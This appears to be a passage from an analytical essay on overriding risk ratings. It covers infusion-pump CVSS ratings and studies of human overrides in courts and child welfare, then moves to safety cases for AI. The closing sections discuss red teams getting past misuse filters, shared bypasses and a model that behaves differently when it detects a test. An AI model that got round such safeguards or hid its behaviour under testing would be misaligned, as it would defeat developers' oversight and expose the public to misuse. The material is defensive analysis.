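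TVA's argument was about who was responsible for the failed barrier, and it gave no reason to think the loop would have worked in an accident. Someone rating the danger to the public would have to treat the stuck valve the same way no matter who caused the defect.

### Compensating controls for medical devices

The NRC usually rates a problem after the operator has fixed it. A software flaw in an infusion pump may still be present while people argue about its rating, so the argument must also cover the risk in the weeks ahead.

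In its 2016 guidance on devices already in use, the FDA classifies the risk from such flaws as controlled if the remaining chance of harm to patients is acceptably low, and uncontrolled if inadequate protections leave it unacceptably high. A maker can take account of compensating controls, which are protections outside the device's design that users can put in place, such as a hospital firewall.

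The distinction affects how fast the maker has to act. For an uncontrolled risk, the maker normally has to report its correction to the FDA. The FDA does not intend to enforce this reporting requirement if nobody has died or suffered serious harm because of the flaw, the maker belongs to an information-sharing group, and the maker meets two deadlines. Within 30 days of learning about the flaw, it has to tell customers, identify interim compensating controls and plan a remedy. Within 60 days, it has to distribute a tested fix. For a controlled risk, the maker can usually treat the fix as a routine improvement.

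A CVSS score helps with only part of this decision, because it does not directly measure harm to patients. MITRE's guide for medical devices makes the scoring more consistent by turning each part of the score into questions about the device. To rate how much an attacker could alter data, for example, an analyst using the guide considers treatment settings, diagnostic readings and patient records separately. Two analysts who disagree can then see which question they answered differently.

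Suppose researchers find a flaw that lets anyone who can reach a pump over a network take complete control of it. The flaw's base score is 9.8, which is rated critical. A hospital keeps its pumps on a separate network behind a firewall and wants a lower rating.

| The hospital's answers | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can reach the pump from any network | 9.8 | Critical |
| The attacker must first get onto the pumps' own network | 8.8 | High |
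| The same, and the attack itself is difficult | 7.5 | High |
| The attacker must physically handle the pump | 6.8 | Medium |

If the isolation is real, the hospital can justify a rating of 8.8. It can justify 7.5 only if something other than the firewall makes the attack difficult, because changing both answers on account of the firewall would count it twice.

The hospital might get to 6.8 by disconnecting the pumps from the network, but this can create new risks for patients. In 2015, the FDA advised hospitals to disconnect Hospira's Symbiq pumps because of security flaws. It warned that staff would then have to update the pumps' drug libraries by hand, which is laborious and prone to error. A compensating control can therefore replace one route to a wrong dose with another, and the assessor has to rate both.

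To show that the pumps are isolated, someone has to try to reach them. A network diagram is weak evidence because it shows what the designers intended. A tester could attempt connections from office computers, the guest Wi-Fi and the supplier's remote link, then list every device on the pump network. If the list includes a maintenance laptop that is also connected to another network, the hospital can't claim the lower rating of 8.8 until someone disconnects the laptop and repeats the test.

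One hospital's firewall isn't enough for the pump's maker to call the risk controlled, because the maker has to consider every hospital that uses the pump, including those with no isolation. The hospital's override and the maker's decision can therefore differ without either being wrong.

### Statements that a product is not affected

Makers can sometimes show that a flaw does not matter in their product. Most devices contain software from other companies, so a flaw in one common component can set off alerts for thousands of products. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format lets a maker respond to these alerts in a form that scanning software can read. For each product and flaw, the maker chooses one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

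Under the minimum requirements that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in 2023, a maker that chooses "not affected" also has to explain why, either in its own words or by choosing one of five standard reasons:

- the product does not contain the component
- it contains the component but not the flawed code
- the flawed code never runs
- an attacker cannot control the flawed code
- protections built into the product already block the attack

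These are all facts about the product, so a hospital's firewall does not qualify. The isolated pump is "affected", and the maker should tell customers what to do about it.

Each reason also needs different evidence. An inventory of the pump's software can show that it doesn't contain a component. To show that the flawed code never runs, engineers must trace every way the program could reach it, and a later update may open a new one. The format requires a reason but doesn't require proof of it. A mistaken statement can do a lot of damage, because scanners in many hospitals may automatically hide the alert and nobody there will know to question it. Makers should therefore keep the evidence behind each statement and check it again with every new version.

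### What a sound record contains

Suppose the hospital fixes critical flaws within seven days and high ones within 30. Lowering the rating from 9.8 to 8.8 lets the flaw remain for 23 more days, and the assessor has to justify that delay in the record. The right-hand column of the example below separates what existing rules require from what is only suggested. The NRC's rules bind its own staff and ISO 14971 applies to device makers, so a hospital that kept this record for its own pumps would do so voluntarily.

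| Item | Entry for the isolated pumps | Required or suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested rating | 9.8, critical, from CVSS version 3.1 | NRC staff must document both the preliminary and the final rating |
| Disputed input | Attacker's position changed from "any network" to "the pumps' own network", which gives 8.8 | NRC staff must list influential assumptions and show how the alternatives change the result |
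| Barrier | A firewall that admits only the drug library server. The base score leaves it out, and no other answer relies on it | ISO 14971 requires makers to record each risk control. The check for double counting is a suggestion |
| Tests | On 3 March, a tester tried to reach the pumps from 12 places and failed each time | ISO 14971 requires makers to verify that each control is in place and works. Recording the number of attempts is a suggestion |
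| Contrary evidence | Until 1 March, a maintenance laptop connected the two networks. Nobody knows for how long | NRC staff must give reasons for rejecting the views of the operator or the peer reviewer. A deliberate search for contrary evidence is a suggestion |
| Signatory | The head of clinical engineering, who did not propose the change | The NRC requires a panel for ratings above green. A named person who did not ask for the lower rating is a suggestion |
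| Conditions | No new devices on the pump network and no changes to the firewall | Suggestion |
| Expiry | 2 April, or as soon as a condition fails | Suggestion |

The entry about the laptop is awkward for the hospital, but it is probably the most useful line in the record. From it, the next reviewer can learn how the isolation failed before and where to look first. The reviewer also has reason to ask how the laptop got there. If suppliers routinely bring their own equipment, a single clean test in March is weak evidence that the isolation held for the rest of the month, and the hospital may need to block unknown devices automatically.

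Assessors can easily leave out conditions and an expiry date, partly because the best-developed rules hardly need them. The NRC's form has no expiry date because the diesel's 30 days are over and will not change. But the pump's firewall can change at any time, so someone has to be responsible for noticing, and the people who manage the firewall have to know that a risk rating depends on it.

What happens if nobody acts on 2 April also matters. If the lower rating continues until someone objects, a forgotten override can last for years. If the rating returns to 9.8, the hospital has to install the fix or repeat the tests, so forgetting causes some unnecessary work instead of leaving patients exposed.

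## Whether overrides make ratings more accurate

Most measurements of overrides come from courts, probation offices, child protection agencies and prescribing systems rather than from aviation, nuclear power or medical devices. Organisations in these settings make thousands of similar decisions a year and often learn within two or three years how a case turned out, whereas a nuclear regulator may never see an accident to compare with its ratings. They also mostly assess people, not systems with barriers. The measurements help explain when human judgement improves on a tool, but a hospital can't use them to work out how often its lowered ratings for infusion pumps are right.

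### Experts and formulas

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts predict better than formulas. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies of this question in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that formulas almost always did as well as experts or better. A meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%.

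This is a reason to be wary of overrides, but it isn't conclusive, because an assessor who overrides a tool has already seen its result and may know something the tool leaves out. In Meehl's own example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, and anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But assessors may think they have information this decisive much more often than they really do.

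### Probation and parole officers

Federal probation officers in the United States score each person on 15 items, and the total puts the person in one of four risk categories. Officers can choose another category if a supervisor approves. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) reports that officers overrode the calculated category for 10.6% of 259,571 people. More than 99% of these overrides raised the rating.

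Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a person police later arrested had a higher rating than a person they did not arrest, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The table covers only people whose rating an officer changed.

| Type of override | Accuracy of the tool's rating | Accuracy of the officers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 0.67 | 0.56 |
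| Under a policy on sex offenders | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| At the officer's discretion | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The policy caused most of the loss in accuracy, because it put nearly all sex offenders in the top category and their ratings no longer distinguished one from another. Officers' own judgement also made the predictions worse, but by less. Their most common reason for overriding the tool was substance abuse, which the tool already counts.

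The main weakness is that a higher rating brings closer supervision, which may prevent crimes. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15% under both sets of ratings. But both sets cover the same people and the same arrests, so the rates would match however well supervision worked. The study also counted arrests for any offence, while a policy on sex offenders may be meant to prevent a few very serious offences.

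The few downward overrides look better. Officers moved 175 people into the lowest category, and police arrested 9.7% of them within two years. The rate was 20.6% among people whom the tool had placed one category above the lowest and whose ratings officers changed at their discretion. Officers had raised nearly all of that second group, so they seem to have had some ability to tell safer people from riskier ones with similar scores. This is weak evidence, because the 9.7% represents only 17 people.

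Canadian studies also found that overrides made predictions worse. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, used records on 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff overrode 15.4% of ratings and raised 94.1% of those, and the adjusted ratings generally predicted reoffending less well. Cohen and colleagues also cite a smaller study by Guay and Parent (2018), in which most overrides lowered the rating (144, against 93 that raised it) and accuracy also fell.

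Raising a person's risk rating can prevent the reoffending that would have shown the rating was right. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose scores were close to a boundary between supervision levels. They treated the assignment of parole officers as random to separate the effect of an override from the kind of person who receives one. Raising the supervision level reduced reoffending, so some ratings that looked too high afterwards may have been right. Lowering the level had no significant effect. Officers may have picked people who needed less supervision, or the extra supervision may have done little for those people.

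### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. A tool recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained about 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released more than half of those it recommended detaining. The tool recommended detention in only about 16% of cases, so the judges were stricter than the tool in roughly ten of every 100 cases and more lenient in eight.

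Judges who release more defendants will see more missed court dates and new arrests, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the expected result of releasing the same share of defendants strictly in order of risk score, lowest first. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

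Good and bad judges overrode the tool about equally often and used its own information in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been accused of a serious violent crime while on release.

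The result depends on an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released. It also comes from one city, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes its sample of 62 judges as small. The finding that some judges can beat the tool is therefore only suggestive, but an average across all assessors could easily hide a few who do.

### Child protection workers

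A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what people do when a tool is wrong. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20 and flags some of the riskiest, and workers need a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged report. For a time, the tool wrongly read some details of a family's history as zero, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

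*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Workers investigated 66% of flagged reports, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. The workers could still open the original records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed.

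The same researchers reached a more cautious conclusion in a later paper with the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). The fault did not affect families at random, so those with understated scores may have been at higher risk in ways that were obvious from the call. These families were more likely to receive services after an investigation. Only 41 reports had a mistaken flag, and workers may have been slightly too ready to comply with it. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people catch scores that are too low, but much less that they catch scores that are too high, which a sound downward override requires.

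*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in Colorado in which teams of social workers could see a risk score for some of 4,681 reports. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among the children in those reports, although the teams investigated no more families and did not simply follow the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone, but they couldn't test this directly because letting the tool decide was legally and practically impossible. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) describes a similar trial with 4,752 reports in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score directed more services to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Both trials measured the effect of showing people a score, so they don't show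 whether any particular disagreement with it was right.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers took notice of very high and very low scores but discounted those in the middle and those they disagreed with. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool relied too much on old history and lacked context. High scores changed only two decisions. The caseworkers may often have been right, but "the tool lacks context" could justify almost any override unless the person also says which fact is missing.

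### Doctors and drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about risky drug combinations, and they often override the warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 such alerts in American primary care, where prescribers accepted 40% of them. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of those overrides appropriate.

A high override rate can therefore be a sign that the tool warns too often. But the reviewers judged the other 158 overrides inappropriate, and 26 of those put patients at greater risk of heart damage. The sample came from the heaviest overriders, so the 68% may not apply to other prescribers. The reviewers judged whether each decision was reasonable, which is easier to establish than whether it harmed the patient.

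### Why the results differ

Overrides seem to help most when the person knows something relevant that the tool leaves out. The Allegheny workers could open the records behind a faulty score, and a doctor may know that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble. But probation officers who raised a rating because of substance abuse were often adding weight for something the tool had already counted.

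People also learn more when they see how their decisions turn out. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) describes software that suggests how urgently emergency patients need care, based partly on their predicted need for surgery or intensive care. A nurse makes the final decision, and the hospital soon finds out which patients needed that treatment. A bail judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done, and someone who rates the risk of a reactor accident may get no useful feedback in an entire career.

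Pressure on assessors also affects overrides. A probation officer who leaves a rating low may be blamed for a later crime, which probably helps explain why so few overrides lower the rating. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but that misconduct hardly changed. Albright, who also studied bail, found that recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges who follow the tool take less of the blame for a mistake. In industry, the pressure is often to lower ratings, because a high rating can delay a product or shut down a plant. The probation studies may therefore be of little use in predicting how often a safety assessor will lower a rating too far.

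Some overrides are decisions about how to respond to a risk, not attempts to predict it better. Judges in Virginia were lenient with young offenders despite their high risk scores, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). A judge may accept that a young person is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence wrong. The NRC avoids confusing the two by requiring staff to keep a finding's colour and argue separately about the response.

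### Averted accidents and overrated risks

Checking overrides against outcomes runs into a selection problem, because the rating decision determines which outcome anyone sees. Suppose a tool rates a pump's risk as high, the hospital adds a second valve, and nobody is harmed for five years. The valve may have prevented an accident, or the risk may never have been high. Suppose instead that an assessor lowers the rating and the hospital adds no valve. If nobody is harmed, the assessor may have been right or just lucky.

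When accidents are rare, it is even harder to tell whether overrides make ratings more accurate. Suppose assessors lower the ratings of 100 systems because they think each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year, when the tool's figure was 1 in 1,000. If the assessors are right, the chance of a year without an accident in any of the systems is 99%. If the tool's figure is correct for every system, the chance is still 90%. By the rule of three, ruling out the tool's figure with 95% confidence would take 30 years without an accident across all 100 systems.

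The bail researchers dealt with the selection problem by using the court's practice of assigning judges by shift, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released some people whom a strict judge would have detained, so the researchers could see how those people behaved when free. Without this comparison, Angelova and colleagues could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool. An organisation can copy the method by assigning cases to assessors at random. It can also count failed barriers instead of accidents, because failed barriers are much more common and auditors can look for them whatever the rating.

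### Auditing an organisation's overrides

The easiest figure to check is the share of overrides that lower the rating. If it is 95%, assessors may be under pressure to lower ratings, or the tool may be deliberately cautious. Checking which scores assessors override can help distinguish the two. Suppose "high" starts at a score of 7 and triggers an expensive review. If assessors lower many scores of 7.1 but few of 8.5 or 6.9, they are probably trying to avoid the review.

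The audit should include hidden overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, a study of drug alerts, counted an alert as overridden if the doctor cancelled the prescription but ordered it again within 48 hours. An assessor can also hide an override by changing answers until the tool produces a lower rating, so the organisation needs to keep every version of the answers.

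The next check compares outcomes for overridden and accepted ratings. In an invented example, a tool rates 900 hospital devices, and assessors lower 150 of its high ratings to medium. Auditors test the main barrier on each device within a week, before the ratings can affect how staff look after the devices.

| Tool's rating | Final rating | Devices | Barriers that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
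| High | High | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| High | Medium | 150 | 24 | 16% |
| Medium | Medium | 500 | 25 | 5% |

If the assessors had picked out devices that belonged in the medium group, about eight of the 150 barriers would have failed. Instead, 24 failed, or 16%, and the difference from the high group's 20% could be due to chance. The lowered devices look much more like the high group than the medium one. This assumes that a failure would be about equally harmful in all three groups.

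The auditors then split the 150 overrides by assessor. One assessor lowered 60 ratings, and 18 of those barriers failed (30%). The others lowered 90, and 6 of those barriers failed (7%). Most of the assessors therefore seem to have had good reasons, and the organisation should find out what they knew before it restricts everyone's overrides. It should also check the first assessor's next batch of overrides, because in a large team someone will have a high failure rate by chance.

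When no outcome is available, a second assessor can re-rate cases without seeing either earlier rating. The sample should include both ratings that assessors lowered and high ratings they accepted, to show whether the second assessor is simply more lenient. Suppose the sample has 40 cases lowered from high to medium and 40 accepted as high. If the second assessor rates 30 of the lowered cases and 8 of the accepted ones "medium", the evidence probably supports most of the overrides. If the numbers are 12 and 10, the lower ratings probably depended more on who did the rating than on the evidence.

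Two assessors can still share a mistaken belief about a barrier, so the sample should include a few devices that an auditor has already found to lack it.

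## Arguing that a barrier on an AI system holds

Suppose the pump maker adds an AI component that suggests how fast each patient should receive a drug. The clamp still stops free flow, but a patient can now also get a wrong dose because the AI suggested it and a nurse accepted it. Barriers on an AI system, usually called safeguards, include filters on its output, limits on what it can do, monitors that watch it, and people who approve its actions.

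Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine mostly deal with narrow AI components, and can often ask for a conventional barrier around them. Developers of general-purpose AI usually have fewer conventional barriers to rely on, and some of their users try to defeat the safeguards.

### Conventional barriers around AI components

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) state in their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. They also doubt that testing alone can give much assurance, because most AI systems have far too many internal states to test. They suggest relying on the design of the wider system instead. If a conventional system keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range, an unexpected failure of the AI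 may do no harm.

In the pump, a mechanical limiter could keep the flow below a dangerous rate whatever the AI suggests, and engineers can test it as they would a valve. Suppose the limiter fails on one demand in 1,000. If nobody knows how often the AI suggests a dangerous rate, the cautious assumption is that it always does, so there could be up to one overdose in 1,000 infusions. If the AI then makes 3,000 suggestions in realistic trials and none is dangerous, the maker could claim with 95% confidence that at most one suggestion in 1,000 is dangerous. Overdoses would then occur in at most about one infusion in a million, provided the limiter fails independently of the AI. A regulator would probably trust the limiter's figure more than the AI's. The limiter does not protect against a dose that is too low.

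According to the joint paper, an AI system warrants more caution when its failure could seriously affect safety and nobody has time to check its output. Engineers who use AI to help design a safety system can verify the result before building anything. An AI system that controls a reactor may act too fast for that, so either it must work properly or a more robust system must handle the failure.

AI can also increase risk indirectly. In the regulators' example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts more demands on the reactor's protection system. A safety case limited to the turbine would not cover this risk.

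The joint paper sets no requirements, and ONR has since tried the approach on particular uses. In a seven-month project, more than 20 people from ten organisations discussed AI that classifies images, for example to find defects in components. ONR (2026) concluded that British regulation can accommodate AI, though it does not treat the findings as a formal regulatory position. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports that in some of the cases, other steps in the work partly made up for the AI's failures. The project is therefore only weak evidence that a safety case could rest on the AI itself. ONR-commissioned research found no suitable way to assure AI where its failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that AI combined with other technology could work in a wide range of nuclear uses.

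Finding enough test cases can be hard even for a simple task. To claim with 95% confidence that an AI system misses at most 1% of defects, a dutyholder would need to show that it caught 299 real defects in a row. If one weld in 1,000 has a defect, that means inspecting about 299,000 welds. ONR suggests deciding early whether artificial examples, or examples from other uses, are appropriate. A dutyholder who used artificial defects would need evidence that they are as hard to spot as real ones.

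ONR also suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them with experience. For example, people could inspect every image at first and count what the AI misses. International regulators have tried similar questions on a mock safety case for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time, as Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports.

Aviation is closer to having detailed rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026, according to AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal. EASA wants evidence that an AI system works within declared operating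 conditions, that its data represent those conditions, and that the results feed into the aircraft's safety assessment.

EASA also released draft guidance in June 2026 on advanced automation, where the user may be far away or absent. Comments closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026).

EASA proposes that an AI tool aviation companies use in their own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The check is therefore the barrier, and the safety case needs evidence that it works. An engineer who reads the AI's answer and finds it plausible has not verified it independently. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists failed to catch wrong suggestions about half the time.

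The FDA has the most experience of the three. It has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). None appears to use generative AI. The FDA cleared most of them because they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, so the number of authorisations doesn't show how reliable the devices are.

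### Changes to an AI component

The FDA reviews devices on the assumption that they will stay largely the same afterwards, but makers expect to keep retraining AI. Since 2022, US law has let a maker include a predetermined change control plan when it asks for authorisation. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make and how it will assess them. If a later change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective, the maker doesn't have to submit the change for review. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the FDA's final recommendations for AI-enabled devices.

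Suppose an AI program finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as each new version finds at least 95% of the fractures in a set of test images. The plan would not cover a version that also looked for tumours.

The plan should also specify how many failed versions the maker may test before it has to investigate, because each extra attempt gives an inadequate version another chance to pass by luck. Using fresh images for each test would not solve this on its own.

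An AI component can get worse even when nobody has changed it, for example if a hospital using it to read X-rays starts treating more children, whose bones look different. ONR warns that both such shifts in data and deliberate upgrades can invalidate earlier claims about an AI system. It wants dutyholders to work out which evidence each change affects, rather than repeat all the tests every time. A new screen might affect only the evidence about how operators read the results, whereas a new camera could affect the evidence about the AI's accuracy.

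Moving an AI component can have the same effect. The three nuclear regulators give the example of a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building. An operator might want to use it in a room with safety equipment, but the original tests would not show how well it works there.

US rules are less settled for unplanned changes. In 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, and Congress asked the agency whether it needed new powers to oversee this. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI over a device's lifetime, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, came out as a draft, and the agency put it on the "B-list" of guidance it planned to finalise.

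### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Some people may ask a general-purpose AI assistant for help with causing harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), shows how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep this risk low. Some of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI. The developer in the example is hypothetical, so the paper does not show that any real product is safe enough.

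Without safeguards, the assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, put filters on requests and answers, checked users' identities, and set up a system for banning accounts. The developer also pays people who report weaknesses, and updates the assistant and its filters every day to fix them.

To test the safeguards, the developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past them. They have a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take to get useful answers. It then estimates how much harm the assistant would add per year:

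R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here R is the expected harm, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful one. p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. The developer calculates R with the assistant and again without it, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

The safeguards enter through the time they cost. If someone makes Q requests a day without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the chances of success are related by:

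p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

Suppose a person makes 60 requests at two a day, which takes 30 days, and evading the safeguards adds 60 days. After 90 days, they have only the chance of success they would have had after 30 days with an unrestricted assistant. The table uses invented numbers for 100 attempts a year, each lasting 90 days.

| | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes per year |
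|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 1 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 0.2 |

The safeguards reduce the assistant's contribution from 0.9 successes a year to 0.1. But this reduction depends on the extra 60 days. If someone finds a quick way past the safeguards and shares it, the contribution goes back up towards 0.9.

The next table lists the claims in the safety case, with evidence from Clymer and colleagues in the middle column and a possible defeater for each claim in the right-hand column.

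| Claim | Evidence offered | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' assessment of tests of its abilities | A route the experts missed |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Its own written policies | It has never practised doing so |
| The test requests resemble real ones | Expert assessment | People misusing the assistant ask for different things |
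| The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for those in use | The only difference is more frequent fixes during the tests, which experts think does not matter | More frequent fixes make the tested safeguards stronger |
| Red team members are more capable than the average novice | The developer hires them for their skill and pays them for success | One person in a large crowd may be better than all of them |
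| The assistant behaves in tests as it does in use | An argument that deliberate deception is implausible for this kind of harm | Signs that it behaves differently when it detects a test |
| The estimate of the time that account bans add is cautious | A separate red team, with experts allowing for illegal methods | The experts underestimate what criminals can do |
| The risk calculation is cautious | Expert assessment | People share weaknesses, so attempts are not independent |
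| The forecast covers a sudden collapse of the safeguards | Simulations and expert assessment | News of the collapse attracts more attempts |
| The forecast risk for the next month is below the limit | The calculation | A mistake in any of its inputs |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them | Someone steals the model |

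This part of the older practice transfers well. A reviewer can challenge each row much as they would the claims about the clamp, and can see what kind of evidence supports it. Six of the 11 claims depend at least partly on expert judgement, and two on the developer keeping to its own policies. The fourth row has the most obvious gap. The experts' reason is that a novice would gain nothing from more than three successful requests a day, which someone should check separately.

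Besides the policies, one of the paper's simulations supports the one-month limit. In it, the safeguards suddenly stop working and the risk takes three months to exceed the risk limit, so a developer that restricted access within a month would act in time. But Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and the model's inputs highly uncertain. They also say this approach would not work for harm that someone could cause within days.

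Google DeepMind plans to use safety cases for misuse too, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). For a model that lacks a dangerous ability, the company would base the case on tests of the model's abilities, with no need for safeguards. Once a model has the ability, the case has to depend on safeguards.

### How much of the older practice developers have adopted

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that developers have adopted the name and basic idea of a safety case but left out much of the practice. Their main objection is that published work on advanced AI mostly addresses whether a finished model is safe to release. In established industries, engineers start the safety case during design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and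 a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

They also found weaknesses in how AI researchers build these arguments. In one published template, a claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without a warrant, which is the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. As a result, a reviewer can't tell why the tests would reveal the danger.

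The criticism of timing applies only partly to the misuse case, because Clymer and colleagues have the developer test the safeguards continuously after release and restrict access if the risk rises too far. But their argument begins with a model that already has a dangerous ability. Under ALARP, a dutyholder would also have to explain why it could not reasonably have trained the model without that ability, since leaving it out would protect people even if every filter failed.

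A developer could reply that, unlike an aircraft maker, it can't list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. Feakins and colleagues accept that advanced AI is new but think the established methods still apply. They are probably right about the early decisions, because a developer can choose its training data and methods long before it knows every use.

Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are useful. Greenblatt, for example, thinks they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Leveson similarly worries about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a good safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so the criticism applies to bad ones. The Nimrod's safety case shows that bad ones can pass review.

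Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case is now weaker evidence that somebody understands the system. People used to learn about a system by writing its safety case, but developers now work under great time pressure, and AI can write a coherent argument that nobody has thought through.

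Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a system should also document their own understanding of it. That person would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and revise it. They would also record what they do not understand and whether it matters. QinetiQ's representative would have struggled to do this for the Nimrod. The researchers worked out tests of this understanding for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, but nobody has taken the tests yet.

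The paper's example starts from a safety case that Google DeepMind published about scheming, the risk that an AI system secretly works against the people using it. One of the paper's authors had led a review of that case. A developer's safety case for its model is not enough to determine whether a customer's product is safe. In the robotics example, the customer also has to consider how quickly it could respond after detecting a problem, whether AI might become more capable during the period the claim covers, and what to do about code already in robots it has sold.

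Barrett and colleagues say that developers do not currently supply their customers with safety cases for their models as components. This leaves customers worse off than the pump maker, which can test another company's clamp by pulling out the tubing. A robotics company can test how well an AI agent writes code, but it probably can't find out how the developer trained the agent or what problems arose during training.

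### Demands from people who search for weaknesses

The formula for failure-free tests requires a fair sample of real demands, but no fixed sample can be fair when people search for demands that make a safeguard fail.

Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 100,000. Passing 4,603 random tests without a miss is enough to claim, with 99% confidence, that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 0.001, and this filter has about a 95% chance of doing so. The claim is true for random requests. But if people make 100,000 varied attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. They can then reuse that request and share it with others. For that request, the pfd is 1 until the developer fixes the filter.

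Counting people instead of requests is more realistic, but the results are still discouraging. If 20 skilled red team members each spend 100 hours on the safeguards and all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 14% of similar people would succeed in that time. If 1,000 such people try after release, up to about 140 could succeed, and one may be enough to defeat the safeguards if that person publishes the method. To be 95% confident that the chance of any of the 1,000 succeeding is at most 5%, the developer would need about 58,000 red team members to fail.

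Red team tests are still useful, because they find weaknesses that the developer can fix and show roughly how much effort an attack takes. But they don't justify a claim that nobody will get past the barrier, which is why Clymer and colleagues rely so heavily on noticing new weaknesses and responding in time.

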